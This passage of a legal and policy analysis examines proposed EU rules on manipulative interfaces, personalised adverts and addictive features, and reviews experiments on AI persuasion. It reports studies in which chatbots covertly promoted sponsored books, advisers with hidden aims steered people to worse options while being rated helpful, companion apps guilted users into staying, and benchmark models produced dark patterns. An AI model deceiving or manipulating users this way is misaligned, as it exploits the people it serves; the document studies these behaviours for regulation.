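The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also redefine vulnerability. The new test, quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to disability, age and credulity. Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, is more critical. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*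 (2026), she argues that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales technique, and that companies infer these weaknesses from behaviour.

The new wording could include serious debt, which the Directive's current list doesn't mention. But "of such gravity" sets a high threshold, which being tired or short of money until payday may not meet. Since the Commission already interprets the current list flexibly in its guidance, a court could treat the new test as narrower than the current one.

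#### A ban on manipulative interfaces for all traders

Article 10(1) would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover a retailer that sells only its own headphones, which Article 25 doesn't cover because the retailer isn't a platform.

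A blacklist would ban particular designs in all circumstances. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it has ten entries, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. She acknowledges that existing law often prohibits such practices, but says this hasn't stopped them from spreading, because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex assessments.

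For the reason she gives, the main benefit of a blacklist is that an authority only has to show that the trader used a listed design. Under the general ban, it has to show how the design is likely to affect consumers. The list wouldn't help with a true "only 2 left" message, though, so the authority would have to argue that targeting people who are short of money is manipulation under Article 10(1).

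At present, only the legislature can extend the Directive's blacklist, but it could empower the Commission to add entries through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself. Sibony and colleagues support this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises a constitutional difficulty, because the EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban could be one.

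The proposal could also narrow the scope of Article 25 of the DSA. The exception in Article 25(2) refers to the old Directive, and the proposal would replace such references in other EU laws with references to the new regulation. If that exception is read broadly, almost every manipulative design aimed at consumers would fall under Article 10 of the new regulation instead. Users might keep much the same protection, because the test is similar, but different authorities could end up enforcing it. Domínguez de Olazábal asks for clarification of how the two bans relate.

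#### Personalised adverts and prices

Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses special categories of data. This would mostly extend the DSA's existing bans to traders that aren't platforms. Adverts based on other kinds of data would remain legal. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission official described personalised advertising to journalists as a lawful business model.

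The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this ban does not appear in Article 12. The ban would have fitted the headphones case best, because it could have covered money problems. An authority could still rely on the general rules, but it would have to prove that the practice was unfair.

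Article 13 covers vulnerability, but only for prices. It would prohibit personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. EU law already requires online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making.

Together, Articles 12 and 13 protect people unevenly. Suppose a shop's software detects that people with money problems will accept a higher price for emergency repairs. If the shop knows about their problems, charging them more could break Article 13. If it charges everyone the same price but uses the same knowledge to choose who sees frightening adverts about burst pipes, neither article applies.

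Under both articles, as under the DSA's ban on profiling-based adverts to minors, traders need not process extra data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This gives companies an incentive not to examine what their software has learned. The current Directive's test of what a trader could reasonably have foreseen is better suited to adaptive systems.

Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, criticises the proposal for leaving the advertising industry's tracking and the trade in personal data largely untouched. He refers to the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), which the Commission published less than two weeks before the proposal. The study found gaps in EU law and concluded that the DSA has not made it clearer whether large platforms'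 measures against harm from their advertising are effective.

#### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 would require traders to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app every day ("streaks") and certain interactions with AI. The KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026, would ban such features for children. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these two proposals are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of EU legislation.

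The Commission considered requiring companies to switch these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Ströbele Romero reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, defended the choice by saying many adults like features such as streaks for exercise or language learning.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. If one user in ten changed the default, autoplay would be on for 90% of users under the proposal but only 10% under the option the Commission rejected. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people who answer such consultations and support action are not typical users.

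Virkkunen's example is a good argument for treating features differently, but it doesn't justify leaving them all on by default. Someone who downloads a language app may well want a streak to keep them practising. Far fewer people who install a video app want features that keep them watching longer than they intended. The proposal could require opt-in for autoplay and endless scrolling while leaving streaks on by default in apps where users have set themselves a goal.

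Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for the Greens in the European Parliament, fears that it will produce another "stupid cookie banner", according to Ströbele Romero. This could happen, because companies would decide how to present the switch. Virkkunen says the switch must be "very visible". Article 29 would also prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules, so a company could not legally hide the switch in a menu. But the Dutch case against Meta over its chronological feeds shows that a dispute about the position of one switch can last a long time.

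ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category, arguing that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction and that a test based on "excessive" use could equally apply to books or television. The proposal shares the DSA's difficulty in telling excessive use from enthusiasm. But the case for a right to switch off autoplay doesn't depend on proving addiction, because the right simply lets people choose whether to continue, as they already can with a book.

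#### Support, opposition and enforcement

BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement from the European consumer organisation, supports the proposal and mentions low-stock warnings that pressure shoppers. It cites a 2022 study in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. The figure shows that such designs are common, but not how many were illegal or how much harm they did.

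Before the proposal, Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies told the Commission's consultation that a new act wasn't needed because existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are right about false stock claims and fake countdowns, where a new ban would mainly make enforcement easier. Their argument is less convincing for retailers' interfaces that manipulate without false statements, where an authority currently has to rely on undue influence or the general clause.

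Enforcement could change more than the substantive rules do. The Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, so it needs a regulation before it can take on large cross-border cases itself. It could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in those cases. National authorities would keep a lower scale for coordinated cross-border cases, with a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned. If a company had a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, including €100 million in those states, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million, while national law would have to set the maximum fine at €4 million or more.

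Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and either could restore the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities or weaken the proposal's other provisions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. If the two institutions adopted it at the end of 2027, companies would have until about the end of 2028 to redesign their interfaces.

Only some of the rules require harm, and the AI Act sets the highest threshold:

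| Rule | Actor | Conduct | Effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: misleading practices | Any trader dealing with consumers | Deceiving consumers or hiding information they need | Likely to change a transactional decision | Not required |
| Directive: aggressive practices | Any trader dealing with consumers | Harassment, coercion or undue influence | Significantly impairs freedom of choice and is likely to change a transactional decision | Not required |
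| Directive: general clause | Any trader dealing with consumers | Lack of professional diligence | Likely to distort economic behaviour materially | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Appreciably impairs informed decisions and changes a decision | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
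| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Materially distorts behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Proposed Article 10 | Any trader with an online interface | Designing, organising or operating a manipulative interface | Likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour; presumed for blacklisted designs | Not required |
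| Proposed Article 12 | Traders, except platforms that the DSA's bans already cover | Adverts based on profiling known minors or using special categories of data | Not required | Not required |
| Proposed Article 13 | Any trader that personalises prices | Prices based on profiling people known to be minors or vulnerable | Not required | Reasonably likely harm |
| Proposed Article 17 | Traders whose services have addictive features | Failing to provide an off switch | The feature encourages compulsive or excessive use, by design or foreseeably | Not required |

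## What experiments show about tailored persuasion

Whether a tailored message affects someone seriously enough for Article 22, or harms enough people to create a systemic risk, depends partly on how much such messages change what people think and do. Researchers have tested how persuasive AI is, how much more persuasive it becomes with data about the person, and how much manipulative designs change behaviour. The sizes of these effects differ a great deal. A chatbot can be very persuasive while making much the same case to everyone, and removing its data about users would then make it only slightly less persuasive.

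### How persuasive AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled humans in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. In the first two, compared with a neutral chat, AI raised agreement by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and randomly recruited members of the public by 4.7. In the third, professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

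The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Persuading people with information is closer to argument than to exploiting their weaknesses, but some of the information was false, and people were very poor at noticing this.

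In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A single conversation of this kind is therefore weak evidence of the "prolonged or permanent impact" that can bring a decision under Article 22.

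#### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

The researchers paid people to take part in these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

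Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation was still about ten times as effective.

The open conversation was very persuasive here too, which is consistent with the experiments with debaters and canvassers. The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when the subject came up, and they hadn't come to discuss economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into a political debate.

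Tadepalli (2026) argues in a forum post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. The lack of visible effects is weak evidence for this, though, because a one-point shift would be hard to notice in an election result or a sales figure.

#### Persuasion while shopping

Covert persuasion worked much better on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

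| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

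The accuracy score gives a zero to anyone who noticed no promotion. What the chatbot wrote accounts for almost all of the difference between 26.8% and 61.2%, and it changed the choice of about 34 people in 100. The warning and labels reduced this effect only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. Rules that rely on disclosure, such as the DSA's duty to label adverts, may therefore do little against a persuasive chatbot.

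Shoppers came to choose a book and depended on the chatbot to describe the options. Its most effective techniques were to attach caveats to the books it was not promoting and to describe them flatly. These techniques are much harder to use against a political opinion someone already holds, which may be why covert persuasion had so little effect in the eight-week experiment.

The effect on people's choices was large, but there was little sign of harm. The books cost no more than $10, and people who had chosen with a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Under consumer law, the test is whether a practice is likely to change a purchasing decision, and a shift of 34 in 100 is strong evidence that it is. The AI Act's bans on manipulation also require significant harm, and choosing a slightly less suitable book would not meet that requirement.

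### How much tailoring adds

In the largest of these studies, tailoring added very little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. The researchers tried telling the model what the person thought and why, and training models on data that included people's age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any method.

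Learning from other people's reactions helped more. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model ranked highest. This added 2.3 points for open-source models with only basic chat training, and 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

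The method resembles an adaptive system, although it didn't keep learning during the experiment. A company could gain more from knowing what works on people in general than from knowing who a particular user is. Limits on profiling individual users would probably leave much of that gain in place.

#### The corrected debate experiment

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) at first seemed to show that personal data made a large difference to persuasion. In the experiment, 900 people held short debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

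With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than an uninformed human opponent of bringing the participant closer to its side. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the facts.

Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so they do not show whether the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gives the correct value as 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The estimate ranges from 3% lower odds with the data to 128% higher, so the experiment is compatible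 with either no benefit or a large one.

#### Why the results conflict

Other studies also disagree about the effects of tailoring and conversation. Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested 1,788 people in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) and found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message. But the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text.

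Part of the explanation may be what researchers measure. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes political adverts that people rated as slightly more persuasive when the text suited their personality. Such ratings don't measure whether the adverts changed anyone's mind.

People in a conversation usually reveal their objections, so even a chatbot with no data about them can respond to what they care about. Extra data about them then helps less than it would in a message written in advance.

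Tailoring also helps only if people respond differently to the same message. A well-supported argument for a policy may work on nearly everyone, in which case the best approach is to give it to everyone. In the headphones example, different messages work best on different users, but tailoring still adds only 0.8 buyers per 100 users.

According to the survey, tailoring can always fall back on the best generic message, so it is more useful to ask which kind of tailoring helps and by how much. Political experiments can't answer this for the headphones app, because it relies on what similar shoppers bought rather than on age or party. The marketplace could find out by sending a random group of customers the best generic message and comparing their purchases with everyone else's.

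### How much manipulative design changes behaviour

In an early experiment, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz tested how interface design affected whether Americans signed up for a dubious identity-protection service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. The aggressive designs annoyed people, but the mild ones provoked little backlash, so a company that wants to keep its customers has reason to prefer them. The mild designs also worked especially well on less educated people.

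#### When users say goodbye to a chatbot

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what companion apps write when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps, ending each chat with a goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty. The figure ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and produced no such replies.

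In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
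| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of conversations where users replied to a manipulative message, about three quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave. This weakens a common defence of engaging designs, that people who keep using a service must want to. It also suggests that regulators shouldn't treat time spent as a measure of satisfaction.

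The experiment is limited because participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions, and even the most effective message added only 82 seconds. That would come to about eight hours a year if the message worked every day. It might not, because in a later experiment the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

#### Hidden aims and benchmarks

People may not notice when an AI works against them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden aim to steer people towards a worse option, such as a fitness tracker with a subscription that is hard to cancel. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, these advisers increased preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of participants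 still called them helpful.

Only 233 people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the result should concern companies that train software on users' ratings, because a high rating doesn't show that the advice was good. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that a system is harmless.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbot models with 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns. The models produced them in 48% of replies overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The overall figure is less alarming than it sounds because all the models are now old, the prompts were deliberately difficult, and one of the six categories was willingness to write harmful material, which often has nothing to do with manipulating the user. No users took part, so the benchmark can't show whether any reply changed a decision. A test like this could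 still help a regulator compare models or check whether a new version has become worse.

### The same effect on one user and on a million

Suppose a marketplace has a million users, and tailored messages lead one more user in 100 to make a €60 purchase than the best single message would. That makes 10,000 extra purchases worth €600,000, but the average user spends only 60 cents more.

This arithmetic applies to counts of people, but most of the political experiments report average movement on a scale from 0 to 100. An average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely.

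#### Why a small average weakens an Article 22 claim

Article 22 concerns the effect on the individual, and an average effect of 60 cents is far less serious than a refused loan. Buyers also cannot tell whether tailoring made the difference. If 60,000 people would have bought after the best single message and 70,000 buy with tailoring, only about one buyer in seven bought because of it. In SCHUFA, by contrast, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case.

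The law requires only a potential effect, so a user doesn't have to prove that she is the one in seven. But she still has to show that the effect would be serious, and buying a pair of headphones usually isn't serious. If the same tailoring sold one user in 100 a loan that cost her €3,000, the average effect would still be only €30 per user, but that borrower could face years of debt. A court should therefore consider how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

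Repetition could strengthen a claim, but the eight-week experiment is a reason not to multiply the effect of one message by the number of messages. If each of 200 messages added 60 cents to the average user's spending, as the first did, the total would be €120, but people may start to ignore the messages long before the 200th.

#### Why it can still support a finding of systemic risk

Under Article 34 of the DSA, the Commission can add up effects on different people. On a platform with 45 million users, an effect that changes the outcome for 1% of users would affect 450,000 people.

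A small effect could matter even more in a close election. If one voter in 100 switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by two percentage points. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment had an effect of about this size on a policy question, though an individual user could hardly call that effect significant.

Besides a large total, the Commission would need evidence of what happened to the 450,000 buyers, such as returns, unpaid bills or complaints. If they were glad to find the product, there would be no harm to reduce.

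#### Averages can hide a large effect on a few people

An average of one extra purchase per 100 users is compatible with very different effects on individuals:

| Who responds to the tailoring | Number of people | Extra purchases per 100 of them | Average extra spending each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users equally | 1,000,000 | 1 | €0.60 |
| One user in five | 200,000 | 5 | €3 |
| One user in 50 | 20,000 | 50 | €30 |

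Every row totals 10,000 purchases, but in the last row tailoring changes the decision of half the people in the group. If the product were an expensive loan, someone in that group would have a much stronger Article 22 claim than the overall average suggests. Evidence of such a group could also help an authority show exploitation of vulnerability under consumer law or the AI Act.

The experiment with companion chatbots offers weak evidence of such uneven effects. After the companion pretended to grab their arm, people stayed for an average of 63 seconds, but the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, was 125 seconds. The average therefore probably describes few of them well. For example, these figures would result if nine people in ten left after 21 seconds and the tenth stayed for more than seven minutes. The real distribution was surely less tidy, and those who stayed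 may have been amused rather than vulnerable.

Some evidence suggests that political persuasion does not hide large differences between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 49 overlapping subgroups defined by demographics, politics and psychology. The AI had a statistically significant advantage in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. But the researchers chose these broad groups in advance, and an adaptive system can find much narrower ones.

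Most experiments are too small to detect an effect limited to one person in 50. A study of 900 people would include about 18 such people, or nine per message if it compared two. If the tailored message persuaded six of its nine and the other message persuaded two, the difference could still be due to chance. A marketplace with a million users would have 20,000 such people, enough to measure the effect precisely.

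## Applying the rules to three adaptive systems, and proving a breach

An adaptive system can satisfy one of these rules and break the next, so a company or an authority has to test it against all of them. It makes sense to ask first whether the software makes an Article 22 decision and whether the company has a legal ground for the profiling. The next questions are whether Article 25 of the DSA applies, whether the company must assess systemic risks, and what other law remains. For three typical systems, the likely answers are:

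| Test | Marketplace message selector | Social network that times notifications | Chatbot that remembers its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply to small purchases or opinions |
| Legal ground for profiling | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent, which must be explicit for political views |
| DSA Article 25 | Mostly gives way to consumer law | Uncertain, but stronger if the network overrides a setting | Only if the chatbot is an online platform, and then mainly for opinions |
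| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | No, the marketplace is too small | Yes | Only if the Commission has designated the service |
| Other law | Consumer law, perhaps the AI Act | Consumer law | Consumer law for sales, little for opinions |

### The marketplace's message selector

Suppose the headphones marketplace has two million users in the EU and its stock figures are always true. The software decides without human involvement what each user sees, but a message about headphones affects a person too little for Article 22 to apply. Article 22 could apply if the marketplace used the same software to sell loans, so the company should repeat this assessment for each new type of product.

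The marketplace is most likely to break the law on the second test, because neither legitimate interest nor vague consent to "personalised offers" lets it use payment data to decide whom to pressure.

The simplest way to comply is to stop using payment and sorting data to choose messages. The marketplace would then send everyone the message about friends and lose 80 sales per 10,000 users, worth €4,800 at €60 each. But if the software has other data, such as the model of each user's phone, it may identify much the same people, so the company would have to check who receives urgency messages after the change.

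Article 25 probably gives way to consumer law, and the marketplace is far too small for the systemic-risk duties.

Under consumer law, an authority could argue that the company directed pressure at a group whose weakness it should have foreseen. The AI Act would help only if some users suffered significant harm. The authority would do better to start with the GDPR, where it doesn't have to prove pressure or harm.

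### A social network that times its notifications

Suppose a social network has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission has designated it as a very large platform. Its software learns when each user is most likely to respond to a notification. When a friend posts something, the software delays the notification until then. For some people that time is 11.40 pm, a few minutes after they have put the phone down.

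One notification has a trivial effect. If the timing of notifications keeps someone on the app for ten extra minutes every night, that is about 61 hours a year. This effect is prolonged but hardly comparable to losing a legal right. Someone whose insomnia became much worse would have a better claim under Article 22, if a court were willing to add up the effects of many notifications.

The network can't rely on its contract with users as a legal ground, because it could announce each post when it appears. Legitimate interest is also doubtful, because people expect to hear that a friend has posted but don't expect the network to delay the news until they are least able to resist it. Allowing notifications on a phone lets the app display them, but it isn't consent to an analysis of when each user is easiest to bring back.

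Users could also argue that a notification such as "See what you missed" is direct marketing for the network's own service, in which case they could object without giving a reason. The data involved may also be sensitive, since a record of when someone opens an app each night is close to a sleep diary. Whether the record counts as health data may depend on how reliably it reveals a sleep disorder.

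Under Article 25, a notification sent to people at a weak moment can be manipulative even if it is accurate. The network would reply that opening the app is a transactional decision, so consumer law applies instead. The Article 25 claim is stronger if a user has switched notifications off and the network starts sending them again under a new category that is on by default. This would override a deliberate choice, as Meta did when it reset users' feeds.

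Articles 34 and 35 offer the clearest route. The Commission has provisionally criticised push notifications, among other features, at TikTok and Meta. The network's risk assessment should report how many notifications it sends at night, how often people open them, and how the figures differ for minors. The network could also deliver notifications to a random group of users in two fixed batches a day and see whether they use the app less at night.

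A quiet period from 10 pm would help less than it seems. Changing the software's goal would deal with the cause, because as long as that goal is to bring people back, the software may learn to send more notifications at 9.55 pm.

An authority acting against a rival too small to have the systemic-risk duties would have to rely on the GDPR or on consumer law, probably its general clause on professional diligence.

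### When a chatbot falls under the DSA

A chatbot doesn't fit easily into the DSA, because its conversations are normally private and its provider's own model writes the replies. To count as an online platform, a service must spread information supplied by its users to the public. To count as an online search engine, it must let people search, in principle, all websites, and it can return the results in any format.

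Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, apply these definitions to the different parts of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot:

| Part of ChatGPT | Their classification |
|---|---|
| Prompts that the service stores | Hosting, but not a platform, because the public can't see them |
| Conversations that users share by link | Not yet a platform, because there is no public directory of them |
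| Custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that paying users create | A platform when other users can find and use them |
| Answers that use a web search | A search engine |
| Answers based only on the model's training | A search engine by analogy |

Others doubt that the categories fit at all. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a service isn't hosting, because the model, not the user, produces the text. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, also said ChatGPT didn't seem to fit any of the Act's main categories.

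The objection about the model's text is sound, but it doesn't affect custom GPTs, whose instructions come from users. The argument about web search is also strong. The AI Act's preamble supports it, stating that a chatbot may provide a search engine if it searches websites and combines the results. The argument about answers based only on training is the weakest because the model doesn't search any websites, though it may serve the same need as a search engine.

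These distinctions produce different results for other chatbots. A companion app where users publish characters for others to talk to is probably a platform. A private companion without web search is probably neither a platform nor a search engine. If a chatbot is part of a very large platform, the Commission can examine it as part of that platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok.

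#### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, compared with 364 million for Google Search, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation.

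The figure counts people who use ChatGPT's search function, so it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversation. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision doesn't seem to separate search from chat. OpenAI could point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

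That seems the better view. Snapchat's users know whether they are posting publicly or writing to a friend, whereas ChatGPT determines automatically when to search the web. A user might ask ten questions in a row, and ChatGPT might search the web for only four of them. If the duties applied only to those four answers, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of one part of a conversation while ignoring the rest.

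The choice of category matters for manipulation because the rules on manipulative interfaces (Article 25), adverts (Article 26), recommender systems (Article 27) and minors (Article 28) bind online platforms. Size alone does not make a search engine subject to them. PPC Land lists Articles 26 and 28 among the rules that matter to advertisers after the designations. This is right for Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day, but doubtful for ChatGPT.

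Whether custom GPTs make part of ChatGPT a platform is disputed. If they do, Article 25 applies to that part however few people use it, because OpenAI is too large for the small-enterprise exemption.

#### Adverts in chatbots

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start showing adverts to people on its Free and Go plans in 31 European countries. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), it promises that adverts are labelled, separate from the answers and have no influence on them. The advertising business has grown quickly, and its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion worldwide by the end of the month, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

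According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026), the system chose adverts at the European launch using the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and the type of device, but not past chats or memories. OpenAI said it would ask users to opt in before it personalised adverts. It doesn't show adverts to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, or next to sensitive topics such as health and politics.

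This is more cautious than most online advertising, but the topic of a conversation can reveal a great deal. Someone may ask how to pay for a funeral, or what happens if they miss a rent payment. If OpenAI links the conversation to an account, using it to choose an advert involves personal data and needs a legal basis, even if OpenAI doesn't call the advert personalised.

Users who want to avoid adverts can pay or accept a free version with lower limits and fewer features. If OpenAI introduces personalised adverts, regulators will have to decide whether that free version is good enough to make users' consent voluntary. It is at least a better alternative than having to pay.

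Article 39 will also require OpenAI to publish an archive of the adverts, including who paid for them and the main criteria for choosing their audience. The archive will cover the labelled adverts that appear below the answers, but it won't show whether the chatbot favoured one product over another in the answer itself, as in the book-shopping experiment.

### A chatbot that remembers its user

Suppose an assistant remembers that a user recently divorced, is often lonely in the evening, runs out of money around the 20th of each month and votes for a particular party. Its developer trained it on users' reactions, and it has learned to bring up such facts when they help to persuade someone. It might steer this user towards a €90 purchase from a shop that pays commission, a €20 monthly subscription, or an opinion on rent control shortly before a referendum.

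None of these would normally meet the threshold in Article 22. The purchase is small, the subscription costs €240 a year and the user can cancel it, and a change of opinion on rent control has no comparable effect on that person's life. A chatbot that steered the user into an expensive loan, or away from medical treatment, could meet it.

Remembering facts may be necessary to provide the service when a user has asked for an assistant with a memory. But under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose generally may not use them for an incompatible one. If a user mentions a divorce to get advice about moving house, the company needs separate consent to use that fact in a sales pitch.

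Political views are a special category of data, so the company needs explicit consent to use them for persuasion. Telling only the chatbot about them doesn't make them public. Using them without that consent is probably the clearest breach in the example. If a political party paid for the persuasion, the rules on political advertising would prohibit profiling based on those views even with the user's consent.

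Article 25 applies only if the assistant is an online platform. If it is, the exception would probably leave the purchase and the subscription to consumer law. But the exception wouldn't cover an opinion on rent control, which is neither a purchase nor a decision about personal data. Article 25 would therefore be most useful against political manipulation, but it doesn't cover such manipulation by a private chatbot.

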